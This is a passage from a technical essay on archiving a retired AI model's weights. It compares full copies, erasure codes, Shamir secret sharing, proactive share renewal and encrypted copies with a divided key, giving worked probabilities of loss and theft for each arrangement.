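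*Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989), by the computer scientist Michael Rabin, describes a method of this kind, which he called information dispersal. Each fragment is 1/*k* of the file's length, so the *n* fragments together take up *n*/*k* times the space of the original. *Network Coding for Distributed Storage Systems* (Dimakis, Godfrey and colleagues, 2008) explains that the fragments can't be any smaller, because *k* of them would then hold less data than the file they have to rebuild. Full copies are the special case in which *k* is 1.

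### Fewer terabytes, more sites

A 3-of-5 archive loses the weights if at least three of its five sites fail. There are ten ways to pick three sites, so with the illustrative 5% risk per site, the chance that exactly three fail is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances of four and five failures brings the total risk of loss to 0.116%. The table repeats the calculation for other arrangements and for a 10% risk.

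| Arrangement | Sites | Storage | Loss at 5% risk per site | Loss at 10% risk per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three full copies | 3 | 6 TB | 0.0125% | 0.1% |
| 3-of-5 code | 5 | 3.3 TB | 0.116% | 0.86% |
| 6-of-10 code | 10 | 3.3 TB | about 0.006% | 0.16% |
| 2-of-5 code | 5 | 5 TB | 0.003% | 0.05% |
| Five full copies | 5 | 10 TB | about 0.00003% | 0.001% |

The 3-of-5 code uses 2.7 TB less storage than three full copies, but is about nine times as likely to lose the weights. The 6-of-10 code has half the risk of three full copies when the risk per site is 5%, but a higher risk when it is 10%. The 2-of-5 code is less likely to lose the weights than three full copies as long as the risk per site is below 25%.

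Operators of large storage systems like erasure codes because coding can match the protection of replication with less redundancy (Cook, Primmer and de Kwant, 2013, *Comparing cost and performance of replication and erasure coding*). For weights this saving is trivial. At the 2008 price that Rosenthal quotes for online storage, 2.7 TB would cost about $2,800 a year, surely much less than guarding a site. For a fixed number of sites, full copies are always the most durable arrangement, as the two five-site codes in the table illustrate. If an archive is short of trustworthy custodians rather than disks, the case for coding has to rest on protection against theft.

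Coding also makes it easier to destroy the weights on purpose. If each of five custodians has an 80% chance of obeying a deletion order, as in the earlier example, all five would obey 33% of the time, so weights stored as five full copies would survive 67% of the time. With a 3-of-5 code, the weights would survive only 6% of the time, because any three custodians can destroy them by obeying.

### Published comparisons

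In *Maintenance-Free Global Data Storage* (2001), Rhea, Wells and colleagues compared coding with copying on a larger scale and found much bigger gains. They described OceanStore, a system meant to run on thousands or millions of servers, and assumed that disks fail independently and that the system restores missing fragments every six months. With a 16-of-64 code, a block of data had a mean time to failure of more than 10³⁵ years. With simple replication using the same amount of storage, which would be four copies, it was less than 35 years.

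Four copies are lost if all four disks die within six months, whereas the coded block is lost only if 49 of its 64 disks do. The two average lifetimes, 35 years for four copies and 10³⁵ years for the coded block, don't seem to be based on the same disk failure rate, but the coded block lasts far longer at either rate. If each disk had about a 35% chance of failing in six months, four copies would last 35 years on average and the coded block about 60 billion. If the chance were about 10%, four copies would last 5,000 years and the coded block 10³⁵.

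According to Dimakis and colleagues, a 2002 comparison by OceanStore researchers Hakim Weatherspoon and John Kubiatowicz found that coding could also cut network traffic by a factor of about ten. But an archive of private weights could hardly use 64 sites, because with a 5% risk of theft at each site, the chance of a theft from at least one would be 96%.

Kotla, Alvisi and Dahlin (2007), in *SafeStore*, modelled a system closer in size to an archive of weights, with three storage companies that each ran eight machines. They compared two ways to use the same total storage, six times the size of the data. In one, any single company could rebuild the data. In the other, rebuilding took two companies, but each kept more spare data internally. Loss was about 10,000 times less likely when any one company was enough. They concluded that durability depends mainly on redundancy between companies and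 only slightly on what each does internally. But the more durable arrangement makes weights harder to keep private, because every company holds enough data to rebuild them.

Failures that share a cause limit the benefit of coding, just as they limit the benefit of extra copies. Latent faults, such as unnoticed bad sectors, reduce it further. Ilias Iliadis of IBM Research added latent faults to a model of erasure-coded storage and found that, at realistic error rates, they shortened the mean time to data loss (summary reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *R&D*, 2023). The expected fraction of data lost each year hardly changed with moderate codes but grew with very powerful ones, presumably because those codes make other causes of loss so rare. Since a single bad block may ruin a model, an archivist of weights should pay more attention to the time to data loss than to the fraction lost.

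If a 3-of-5 archive has already lost two sites, a bad block in any of the three remaining fragments would be permanent. Custodians can reduce this risk by adding redundant blocks inside each fragment, as they can with a full copy.

### What a thief gets from one fragment

To rebuild the complete weights, a thief has to rob as many sites as the threshold requires. The table again uses the illustrative 5% risk of theft per site.

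| Arrangement | Size of one holding | Thief robs at least one site | Thief gets the complete weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full copies | 2 TB | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-5 code | 1 TB | 22.6% | 2.3% |
| 3-of-5 code | 667 GB | 22.6% | 0.116% |
| 6-of-10 code | 333 GB | 40.1% | about 0.0003% |

The last column is based on the overly pessimistic assumption that all stolen fragments reach the same thief, but also on the overly optimistic one that robbing one site makes the others no easier to rob. A state that wanted the model would attack all the sites, perhaps through a supplier they share. Even so, a high threshold clearly makes it much harder to steal the complete weights.

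Erasure coding doesn't keep the fragments secret, though. Erasure codes often store the raw pieces of the data among the fragments. *TALICS³* (2024), which describes a simulator for tape libraries, calls such codes "systematic". The eight-bit example was systematic, since two of the three custodians held plain halves of the weights. In a systematic 6-of-10 code, six of the ten sites hold raw slices of the model, and a thief has a 26.5% chance of robbing at least one of those six.

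An archive could use a non-systematic code, in which every fragment mixes all the slices. A thief would find such a fragment harder to use, but mixing doesn't encrypt the weights. The parity fragment 1101 looks meaningless, yet anyone who knows that one half of the weights is 1011 can work out the other. Smith and colleagues therefore treat erasure coding, like replication, as a way to keep data available, and rely on other methods to keep it confidential.

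The value of a raw slice to a thief depends on how the developer divides the model. A thief who has only the first third of the layers can't run the model, because the final layers produce its answers. But RAND warned that in a model made of many experts, perhaps a quarter of the weights would be enough to be dangerous, and one slice in a 3-of-5 code contains a third. A careless division could put the dangerous part at a single site. The developer can avoid this by assigning individual weights to the slices in turn, so that each slice has a third of every layer and expert but no complete layer or expert.

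A thief could still try to fill the gaps in such a slice by further training. This would presumably take less computing than training from scratch, since a third of the weights are already correct, but it's hard to say how much less. Before deposit, the developer could blank two-thirds of the weights in a test copy and measure how much computing it takes to restore the model's abilities. Without that measurement, an archive should treat the theft of a raw slice as a serious breach.

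A stolen fragment also stays useful to a thief as long as the archive exists. In a 3-of-5 archive, a thief who has one fragment needs only two more and may have decades to get them. Dividing the weights again with a different Reed-Solomon code wouldn't help much, because old and new fragments are equations in the same unknowns, and a thief can generally solve them together. Encrypting the weights before coding them would make stolen fragments unreadable without the key, but the archive would then have to keep the key safe too.

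### Repair can put the whole model in one place

A custodian can replace a lost full copy by copying another one. Replacing a lost fragment is harder because no other site has the same fragment. As Dimakis and colleagues describe, the new custodian usually collects *k* other fragments, rebuilds the file and computes the missing fragment from it.

In a 3-of-5 archive, replacing 667 GB means moving 2 TB, and the new custodian's machine receives enough to read the complete weights. An intruder on that machine could save everything that passed through, even if the machine processed the file one block at a time and erased each block afterwards. The chance that an archive needs at least one such repair over its life is 22.6% with five custodians and 40.1% with ten.

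In OceanStore, the party responsible for the data regularly tries to reconstruct every block and then sends out new fragments. This is less risky because, as Rhea and colleagues explain, users encrypt their data first, so the servers can't read it. Unencrypted weights would have to be rebuilt inside a sealed machine that could output only the replacement fragment.

Small repairs are much safer. To fix one bad 4,096-byte block in a 3-of-5 archive, a custodian needs only the matching blocks from three other custodians, about 12 kilobytes in all.

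Dimakis and colleagues also found a way to replace a fragment without rebuilding the file, using regenerating codes. In their example, a 2-megabit file is stored with a 2-of-4 code, and each site holds two packets of 0.5 megabits. When one site fails, each of the three survivors mixes its two packets into one and sends it to the new site. The new site receives 1.5 megabits, instead of the 2 needed to rebuild the file, and mixes them into two packets to store. They proved that no method could do this with less traffic unless the sites stored more.

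For a file of size *M* and *d* helpers, the least traffic needed with fragments of the usual size is

Repair traffic = M · d / [k · (d − k + 1)]

If only *k* sites help, this equals *M*, the whole file. With more helpers it falls. If each site stores somewhat more, the new custodian can receive only as much as it will keep:

Repair traffic = data stored per site = 2 · M · d / (2 · k · d − k² + k)

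The table applies both formulas to a 2 TB set of weights with a 3-of-5 code and four helpers.

| Repair method | Each site stores | Total storage | New custodian receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 667 GB | 3.3 TB | 2 TB |
| Regenerating, least storage | 667 GB | 3.3 TB | 1.33 TB |
| Regenerating, least traffic | 889 GB | 4.4 TB | 889 GB |

An archive that seldom makes repairs gains little from the lower traffic, but either regenerating code improves secrecy because the new custodian never receives enough data to rebuild the weights. The code with the least traffic sends the new custodian no more than it will store, though each fragment is a third larger and so more useful to a thief. Repairs with these codes need all four surviving sites, so if two sites fail together, the archive has to rebuild the whole file.

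The replacement fragment in the 2-of-4 example is a new mixture, so it wouldn't match a hash of the lost fragment. *Optimal Exact-Regenerating Codes for Distributed Storage at the MSR and MBR Points* (2010) gives codes that recreate the lost fragment exactly. An archive that relies on hashes recorded at deposit should prefer these codes.

Another option is to keep one full copy and make new fragments from it. Dimakis and colleagues, who attribute this approach to Rodrigues and Liskov, object that it complicates the system and that nobody can make new fragments while the full copy is missing. But it suits a developer that intends to keep its own full copy anyway. If the developer has one full copy and five other custodians hold 3-of-5 fragments, the chance of loss is about 0.006% and the chance that a thief gets the complete weights is 5.1%. Both are well below the figures for three full copies,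 and the total storage is 5.3 TB instead of 6 TB. However, the archive needs six sites, and there is still a 22.6% chance that a thief steals at least one fragment.

### Checking fragments that are all different

LOCKSS libraries can detect damage by voting because they all hold the same content. The fragments in an erasure code all differ, so a mismatch between them isn't evidence of damage. Kotla and colleagues rejected LOCKSS-style comparison for this reason and designed a three-stage audit instead.

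1. When a storage company receives a fragment, it signs a receipt that includes the fragment's hash, and the owner checks the hash.
2. At each audit, the company hashes its fragment together with a fresh random number and signs the result.
3. The auditor obtains the data for a random sample of these answers and checks them.

A company that hides a data loss at the second stage of the audit signs a false statement, which the owner can prove false with the receipt and the data. In one model, spending 20% of the system's resources on audits was enough to detect a lost block within a week. When a company lied about its losses, data was about 100 times less likely to be lost with these audits than with none.

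The third stage is a problem for private weights, because the auditor has to fetch the fragment or rebuild it from others. The owner in *SafeStore* encrypts everything first, but an archive of unencrypted weights could instead use the keyed hashes from Juels and Kaliski's simple method. The developer would prepare a separate series of hashes for each fragment while it still had the whole model. For five fragments and monthly audits over 30 years, this would take about 333 hours of hashing at 1 GB per second, compared with 200 hours for a single full copy.

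Each fragment also needs its own reference hash, because one bad fragment can spoil the rebuilt file without warning. If the parity fragment in the eight-bit example decays from 1101 to 1100, the archive will rebuild the second half as 0111 instead of 0110. A 3-of-5 code can survive two bad fragments if the archive knows which ones are bad, but can correct only one if it doesn't. Before hashing the fragments and sending them out, the developer should also check that they rebuild the weights correctly.

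Custodians can still check their fragments against each other if they use a fingerprint that preserves the arithmetic of the code. An ordinary hash doesn't preserve it. In the eight-bit example, each custodian can make a fingerprint by comparing the first two bits of their fragment with the last two, again writing 1 where they differ.

| Fragment | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| 1011 | 01 |
| 0110 | 11 |
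| 1101 (parity) | 10 |

Comparing the first two fingerprints, 01 and 11, gives 10, the fingerprint of the parity fragment. So the three custodians can test whether their fragments are still consistent by exchanging two bits each. A real fingerprint would be longer and depend on a fresh random number at each audit, so that a dishonest custodian couldn't prepare a false fragment to match. With a 3-of-5 code, the five fingerprints would also show which fragment was wrong, if only one was.

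## Can each custodian hold a share that reveals nothing?

Secret sharing divides a file among custodians so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. A thief who takes one share gets 2 TB of random-looking numbers and can't recover any weights from them, even with unlimited computing power, whereas an erasure-coded fragment would reveal part of the model. Secret sharing needs more storage than erasure coding because each share has to be as large as the weights.

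*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that the cabinet opens only if at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method needs only one number per person.

### How one number becomes three shares

Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The dealer, who makes the shares, picks a random number from 0 to 16, here 5, and draws the line 11 + 5*x*. The secret is the line's height at *x* = 0, and the shares are its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3.

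| Custodian | Height of the line | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 5 = 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 11 + 10 = 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 + 15 = 26 | 9 |

If custodians 2 and 3 meet, they see that the line rises by 9 − 4 = 5 at each step. Going back two steps from 4 gives −6, which is 11 modulo 17.

A thief who has only the first share knows that the secret and the slope add up to 16. If the secret is 0, the slope is 16; if it is 1, the slope is 15, and so on. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so the thief knows no more about the secret than before the theft.

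For a threshold of *k*, the dealer hides the secret *s* behind *k* − 1 random numbers:

q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

The modulus *p* is a prime larger than both the secret and the number of shares. A 3-of-5 scheme uses a parabola, so two stolen shares fit every possible secret equally well.

Shamir advises cutting long data into short blocks and sharing each one separately. Blocks of 16 bits are long enough for up to 64,000 custodians, so the dealer could share a model one weight at a time. For a 3-of-5 scheme, each weight needs two fresh random numbers, which adds up to 4 TB for the whole model. These numbers should come from a physical source such as thermal noise. If a program generated them from a short seed, the secrecy would depend on nobody ever working out the seed.

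### Why a share can't be smaller than the weights

In the 2-of-3 example, a thief who has the first share cannot rule out any of the 17 possible secrets. Adding a second share would determine the secret, so each possible secret must correspond to a different second share. That share therefore needs at least 17 possible values, as many as the secret has. The same argument applies to any scheme in which fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing, so Smith and colleagues call the extra storage provably unavoidable.

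Five shares of a 2 TB model take up 10 TB, as much as five full copies and three times as much as a 3-of-5 erasure code. At the 2008 price for online storage that Rosenthal quotes, the extra 6.7 TB would cost about $7,000 a year. Tripling the storage rules out secret sharing for many large archives, but not for one that holds a few models.

### Choosing the threshold for five custodians

The threshold affects the chances of losing the weights and of a thief rebuilding them exactly as it does with an erasure code. With the illustrative 5% risks of loss and theft, raising the threshold makes a thief less likely to rebuild the weights but makes losing them more likely.

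| Arrangement | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Five full copies | about 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| 2-of-5 shares | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3-of-5 shares | 0.116% | 0.116% |
| 4-of-5 shares | 2.3% | 0.003% |

A 3-of-5 archive is about 43 times safer than a single copy against both loss and theft, which no number of full copies can achieve. The 2-of-5 and 4-of-5 schemes also beat a single copy on both counts, but 2-of-5 protects much less against theft than 3-of-5 does, and 4-of-5 much less against loss. On these figures, 2-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 only if losing the weights would be at least 19 times as bad as having them stolen, and 4-of-5 only if theft would be at least 19 times as bad as loss.

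Shamir recommends schemes like 3-of-5, where the threshold is a bare majority. If a fire destroyed two of the five shares and thieves read two of the other three, the weights would still be recoverable and secret. A 2-of-3 scheme has a 0.725% chance of losing the weights and the same chance of exposing them to thieves, and it needs 6 TB of storage. A 4-of-7 scheme lowers both chances to 0.019% but needs 14 TB and seven custodians.

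Shamir also shows that some people can be given more power than others by giving them extra shares. A developer could keep two shares of a six-share scheme with a threshold of three and give one each to four other custodians. The developer could then recover the weights with the help of any one custodian, and if the developer failed, any three of the others could recover them. If each custodian, including the developer, had a 5% chance of losing its shares and a 5% chance of having them stolen, the chance of losing the weights would be 0.07% and the chance of theft just under 1%, because a thief who robbed the developer would need only one more share.

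Audits also become less dangerous, because an employee who opens a vault to check a share sees nothing useful. If, as before, each opening carries a 0.1% chance of theft and each custodian opens its vault once a year for 30 years, three full copies would have a 21.6% chance of theft, while 3-of-5 shares would have a 0.42% chance.

### Collusion and shared flaws

All these figures assume that thefts are independent. But three custodians could combine their shares without leaving a trace, because copying a share doesn't change it.

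A dishonest custodian does take a risk in looking for partners. Suppose each of the other four has a 20% chance of agreeing (again an illustrative figure), and anyone who refuses reports the approach. With a 2-of-5 scheme, the plot succeeds 20% of the time. With 3-of-5, the first two custodians approached must both agree, so it succeeds only 4% of the time. This protection disappears if the custodians are subsidiaries of one company or already know which of their colleagues are corrupt.

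A single cause that affects several shares at once is probably the greater danger. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw exposes at least three shares, the chance of theft rises from 0.116% to 1.1%. A 1% chance of an event that destroys at least three shares raises the chance of loss by the same amount. If these dangers come only from the sharing arrangement, such as a fault in its software, 3-of-5 keeps its advantage over a single copy until the chance of either kind of event reaches about 4.9%.

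A common cause can destroy a 3-of-5 archive by reaching only three custodians, whereas five full copies survive an event that destroys four of them. No single government, contractor or software supplier should therefore have power over more than two of the five shares. This requires spreading the shares across at least three countries. With three countries, two would hold two shares each and the third would hold one, so two governments acting together could still get three shares.

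### POTSHARDS, an archive without encryption

Smith and colleagues describe POTSHARDS as the first full archive designed and tested around Shamir's scheme. Storer, Greenan and colleagues (2007) wanted it to keep medical and legal records secret for decades, possibly long after the people who stored them were gone.

Storer and colleagues avoided encryption because keys get lost, ciphers age, and a thief who has copied encrypted data can wait until somebody breaks the cipher. To renew the encryption without seeing the plain data, an archive has to add each new layer over the old ones, and losing any of the keys can make the file unreadable. The researchers therefore required that the archives together be able to recover everything without a key or an index from outside.

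Their software processes a file in four layers.

1. It cuts the file into blocks, of 750 KB in the tests, and gives each one a name and a hash.
2. It splits each block into two pieces for secrecy. One piece is random, and the other marks where the block differs from it, so a reader needs both.
3. It turns each piece into three shares with Shamir's 2-of-3 scheme, so that a reader can manage if an archive is temporarily closed.
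4. It distributes the shares so that no archive has enough to rebuild the data.

Two pieces with three shares each take up six times the original space, or 12 TB for a 2 TB model. If six custodians held one share each, and each share had a 5% risk of theft and a 5% risk of loss, the chance of the model being stolen would be 0.005% and the chance of losing it would be 1.4%. The chance of loss is higher because losing two shares of either piece would make the model unrecoverable. POTSHARDS lowers the risk of loss with a separate erasure code that works across unrelated shares at different archives.

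That code can restore a failed archive without showing its contents to the others. Each surviving archive masks its data with random numbers and passes a running total to the next. It sends the random numbers directly to the replacement archive, so only the replacement can remove them. In a test with eight small archives, rebuilding ran at 14.5 MB per second. At that rate, rebuilding a 2 TB share would take about 38 hours.

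The same kind of masking works on Shamir's shares. In the 2-of-3 example, the third share is always twice the second minus the first. If custodian 3 loses its share, the other two secretly agree on a random number, say 6, and each sends a message to a replacement custodian. Custodian 2 sends 2 × 4 + 6 = 14, and custodian 1 sends −16 − 6, which is 12 modulo 17. The replacement adds the two messages to get 26, which is 9 modulo 17, the lost share. It learns nothing else, whereas a custodian who rebuilds an erasure-coded fragment in the ordinary way learns more than that fragment.

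POTSHARDS has no central list of which shares belong together, because a dishonest insider could use it to work out which shares to steal. Each user keeps a private index instead. If the index is lost, the user can still recover the data with "approximate pointers". Each share points to a range of names that includes the name of the next share of the same piece, and the last share points back towards the first, so the shares form a ring. The user proves their identity to every archive, collects all their shares, follows the pointers and tries only the combinations that form a ring. A hash inside each rebuilt piece confirms which combination is correct.

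A thief with one share would have to steal every share in the range it points to, then every share in the ranges those shares point to. Many of the thief's requests would be for names that don't exist, which the archives could notice.

In 2009 Storer, Greenan and colleagues published a longer *POTSHARDS* paper with new measurements. With a 3-of-4 scheme, the ring method recovered 2,600 secrets in 21 minutes. Following every possible chain of pointers took almost five hours. Without pointers, recovering 50 secrets took 50 hours.

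An archive of weights hardly needs this machinery. It has a few very large shares held by known custodians, so it can label each share with its model and the number of shares needed to rebuild it. The speed of splitting and rebuilding matters more. The last two columns give times for a 2 TB model, calculated from the measured speeds.

| Splitting | Storing | Retrieving | Storing 2 TB | Retrieving 2 TB |
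|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 MB/s | 16.7 MB/s | 12 hours | 33 hours |
| Shamir 2-of-3 only | 8.1 MB/s | 9.3 MB/s | 2.9 days | 2.5 days |
| Both layers | 4.2 MB/s | 6.1 MB/s | 5.6 days | 3.8 days |

These times are extrapolations from a 25 MB test on a single client machine of the period. Current hardware should be much faster, and several machines can split different parts of a file at once. Even at the old speeds, less than a week is acceptable for a task an archive does once per model.

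### What happens if a custodian returns a false share

Shamir's basic scheme doesn't reveal whether a share is genuine. If custodian 2 returns 5 instead of 4, the line through that and the first share gives a secret of 10, which looks as plausible as the correct 11. A dishonest custodian can also choose the error. When these two shares are combined, adding 1 to the second subtracts 1 from the result, whatever the secret is. A custodian who knows how the weights are laid out could therefore damage particular ones without reading any of them.

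A reference hash of each share is enough to catch this if the shares never change, as it is for erasure-coded fragments. Publishing a 32-byte hash of a share reveals at most 256 bits, even to a thief with unlimited computing power, and the model has 16 trillion bits.

Hashes can't show whether a dealer made inconsistent shares. A developer has no reason to do that to its own archive, but some methods of renewing shares require every custodian to act as a dealer. Verifiable secret sharing lets the recipients check that their shares are consistent. In Feldman's version, the dealer publishes a disguised form of the secret and of each random number.

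In the example, the dealer could disguise the secret and the slope as powers of 8 modulo 103, which works because these powers repeat every 17 steps. The secret 11 becomes 8¹¹, or 23, and the slope 5 becomes 8⁵, or 14. Custodian 2 holds the share 4, so it computes 8⁴ and gets 79. It then computes 23 × 14² from the published numbers and also gets 79, so the share is on the line. A false share of 5 would have given 14, which does not match 79.

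With large enough numbers, nobody knows a practical way to undo the disguise on an ordinary computer. But a quantum computer could, and a single 16-bit weight has so few possible values that anyone could try them all. Pedersen's version adds more randomness, so no computer can extract anything about the secret from the published values. A dealer could still cheat by solving the hard mathematical problem behind the scheme, but would have to solve it while handing out the shares. Smith (2024), in *Long-Term Secure Archival Using Proactively Secret-Shared Datastores*, considers this acceptable, because solving the problem decades later would not let anyone falsify shares the custodians had already checked.

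One drawback is that the published values can take up more space than the weights. In a simple 3-of-5 version, a dealer who handled the weights in 32-byte blocks would have to publish three 32-byte values for each block, which comes to 6 TB for a 2 TB model.

### What happens if a thief has decades

A thief who steals one share this year can keep it and look for the others later. Storer and colleagues admitted that they didn't know how to defend POTSHARDS against intrusions spread over many years, even if somebody detected them.

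Shamir had already suggested the remedy of changing the random numbers but not the secret. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) showed how custodians can do this themselves without putting the secret together. Each custodian draws a random line through the origin and sends every custodian the line's height at that custodian's position. Each then adds the heights it receives to its old share. Since the new lines are all zero at *x* = 0, the secret stays at 11.

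| Custodian | Old share | From custodian 1 (3*x*) | From custodian 2 (7*x*) | From custodian 3 (12*x*) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The new shares lie on the line 11 + 10*x*. A thief who combined the first custodian's old share, 16, with the second custodian's new share, 14, would calculate a secret of 1.

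The thief now has to rob enough custodians between two renewals. In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, a secret lasts five years, and renewing the shares weekly cuts the thief's time from five years to one week. The table shows the chance that a thief gets three of five shares of the same generation in 30 years, if the risk of theft is spread evenly over that time. The last column is for a much more determined thief.

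| Renewal | 5% risk of theft per custodian | 50% risk of theft per custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.116% | 50% |
| Every ten years | 0.014% | 17.7% |
| Every five years | 0.004% | 6.4% |
| Every year | 0.00015% | 0.34% |

Renewal helps most against the thief an archive should fear most, one who can probably get into any single site eventually. But it works only if custodians destroy their old shares, including backups, since three old shares from the same generation still reveal the whole secret. It also doesn't stop an intruder who stays in a machine and reads the new share. Herzberg and colleagues assume that custodians can expel intruders by restarting their machines, which Smith considers unrealistic because a custodian may not notice the intrusion or may itself be dishonest. Their protocol also requires that fewer than half of the custodians be corrupt in each period, so its guarantees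 cover a 3-of-5 scheme with two corrupt custodians but not a 4-of-5 scheme with three.

Renewal also requires a lot of network traffic, because every custodian sends every other custodian something as large as a share. With five custodians and a 2 TB model, each renewal takes 20 transfers totaling 40 TB. Each custodian would send 8 TB, which would take more than 13 years under the limit of 50 GB a month that RAND suggests for its highest security level. An archive therefore can't combine a tight cap on outgoing data with frequent renewal over the network.

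Couriers could carry the drives instead, and a simpler arrangement would need only five drives. One outside party, who never sees the weights, could draw the random curves through zero and send each custodian 2 TB of numbers to add to its share. If that party leaked the numbers, a thief could use them to convert old shares into new ones, making the renewal useless, but could learn nothing about the model from the numbers alone. The custodians would have to check that the curves passed through zero, because otherwise the renewal could alter the weights. For a retired model in well-guarded vaults, renewing every five or ten years, and after any suspected break-in, seems more sensible than renewing every week.

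Each renewal also makes the reference hashes of the old shares useless, so the custodians need new hashes. They can test the new shares against each other with short fingerprints that preserve the arithmetic, as with erasure-coded fragments. The original hash of the weights stays valid, but they can use it only after rebuilding the model.

Over decades, some custodians will drop out. Smith describes a method that Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia published in 1997. Each old custodian splits its share among the new ones, who combine the pieces into fresh shares. The number of custodians and the threshold can both change. Smith knew of no secure archive that had implemented either kind of renewal by September 2024, so the case for renewal rests on mathematics and on systems built for other purposes.

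A share could leak a little without being fully exposed, for instance through a flaw in the machine that stores it. Smith warns that in the worst case, one bit from each share is enough to reconstruct the secret. The danger is smaller with few custodians. If five custodians each leak one bit, those bits can't determine a single 8-bit byte, though they could narrow down its value.

### Saving space by giving up some secrecy

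Ramp schemes lie between erasure coding and full secret sharing. All three can use the same parabola, but they differ in how many of its three coefficients are data rather than random. The table compares them for a 2 TB model and a 3-of-5 threshold.

| Scheme | Data and random numbers per curve | Size of each holding | Total | One stolen holding reveals | Two reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure code | 3 data, 0 random | 667 GB | 3.3 TB | a third | two-thirds |
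| Ramp scheme | 2 data, 1 random | 1 TB | 5 TB | nothing | half |
| Shamir's scheme | 1 data, 2 random | 2 TB | 10 TB | nothing | nothing |

The chance of loss is 0.116% in every case. The chance that a thief learns anything is 22.6% with the erasure code, 2.3% with the ramp scheme and 0.116% with Shamir's scheme.

The "half" in the table means one equation for every two weights. If the two weights are 11 and 5 and the random number is 3, the curve is 11 + 5*x* + 3*x*², and the first two shares are 2 and 16 modulo 17. A thief with both shares can eliminate the random number and learn that three times the first weight plus twice the second is 9 modulo 17. That leaves 17 possible pairs out of 289. With a real model the thief might do better, because some weight values are much more common than others, so some of the remaining pairs would be far likelier.

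Smith mentions that a related method, packed secret sharing, could reduce storage, but would prefer to look for cheaper storage media. For a single model, the 5 TB that a ramp scheme saves matters little compared with a twentyfold increase in the chance of a partial leak. The better argument for a ramp scheme is that it also halves the traffic for each renewal.

### Using the weights puts a full copy back together

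To run the model in the ordinary way, somebody has to combine three shares on one machine, which then holds a full copy. Shamir considered the same problem for a company that signs its cheques with a secret key. His solution was a device that accepts cards from any three executives, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. An archive could similarly use a sealed machine that runs the model and is wiped afterwards, but the 2 TB of weights would have to stay in it for as long as anyone was using the model.

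Herzberg and colleagues mention an exception, in which the holders jointly compute a result without combining their shares. This suits a short calculation such as a digital signature. A large language model needs an enormous number of multiplications for each word it produces. Between these multiplications are steps that no custodian can do with only their own share, so the custodians would have to exchange data constantly. An archive should therefore plan on rebuilding the weights from the shares.

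Rebuilding the model from its shares should also be rare. If each rebuilding carries a 0.1% chance of theft, the illustrative figure for opening a vault, two rebuildings add about 0.2%, which is more than the 0.116% chance that thieves collect three shares over the archive's whole life. The developer can test the shares at deposit, while it still has the complete model, and use hashes and fingerprints for later checks.

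## Can many encrypted copies be kept and only the key divided?

An archive can encrypt the weights, hand out full copies of the ciphertext, and divide only the key among custodians with Shamir's scheme. The key is 32 bytes long, so five shares fit on five index cards, whereas five shares of a 2 TB model fill 10 TB. A thief must then steal both a copy of the ciphertext and enough shares of the key. But secrecy now depends on a cipher, and nobody can promise that a cipher will stay unbroken for decades.

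### Three copies and a 3-of-5 key

A developer could set up the archive in four steps.

1. It generates a random 32-byte key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. It gives identical copies of the ciphertext to three custodians.
3. It divides the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, and gives them to five other custodians.
4. It rebuilds the key from the shares, checks that this key decrypts the ciphertext correctly, and destroys its own copy of the key.

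The check in the fourth step is essential. If the developer divided the wrong key by mistake, the shares would be consistent with each other but useless. Even a 1% chance of such a mistake would outweigh every other risk of loss in this design.

With the illustrative 5% risks, there is a 0.0125% chance that all three ciphertext custodians lose their copies and a 0.116% chance that at least three key custodians lose their shares. The weights are lost if either happens, so the total risk of loss is 0.128%. A thief needs at least one copy of the ciphertext (a 14.3% chance) and at least three key shares (0.116%), and the chance of getting both is 0.017%. The theft figure holds only if nobody breaks the cipher and a thief who robs one group of custodians is no more likely to rob the other.

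| Ciphertext copies | Key | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-of-5 | 5.1% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 3-of-5 | 0.128% | 0.017% |
| 5 | 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 0.026% |
| 3 | 3-of-7 | 0.013% | 0.054% |
| 3 | 4-of-7 | 0.032% | 0.003% |

With three copies and a 3-of-5 key, the key accounts for about 90% of the risk of loss, so two more copies of the ciphertext barely help. Two more key custodians help much more and add only 64 bytes of storage. A thief also needs the ciphertext, so the archive can use a fairly low threshold for the key. A 3-of-7 key makes loss about ten times less likely than a 3-of-5 key, and the chance of theft is still only about one in 1,900.

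The custodians who hold the ciphertext should be separate from those who hold shares of the key. If five custodians each held a copy of the ciphertext and a share of the key, a thief who robbed three of them could decrypt the weights. The chance of theft would be 0.116%, seven times as high as with separate groups, and the archive would use as much storage as full secret sharing.

Ordinary libraries or cloud companies can hold the encrypted copies, because they can't read them. The copies are identical, so these custodians can compare them by voting, as LOCKSS libraries do, and send each other repairs over the internet. The key custodians must be trustworthy, but they need only a safe, not a data centre, so they should be easier to find.

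Dividing the key also makes deletion easier. If three of the five key custodians destroy their shares, nobody can read any copy of the weights again, including copies that the developer forgot about. A developer could use this if it discovered that its retired model was dangerous, but a hostile government could use it too, as it could with a 3-of-5 erasure code.

### Does encryption only replace one preservation problem with another?

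Maniatis and colleagues objected that encrypting documents only turns the problem of preserving them into one of "preserving and controlling access to the encryption key". They thought the secret key would be effectively impossible to copy, audit or repair, and that recovering from a leak would be extraordinarily difficult.

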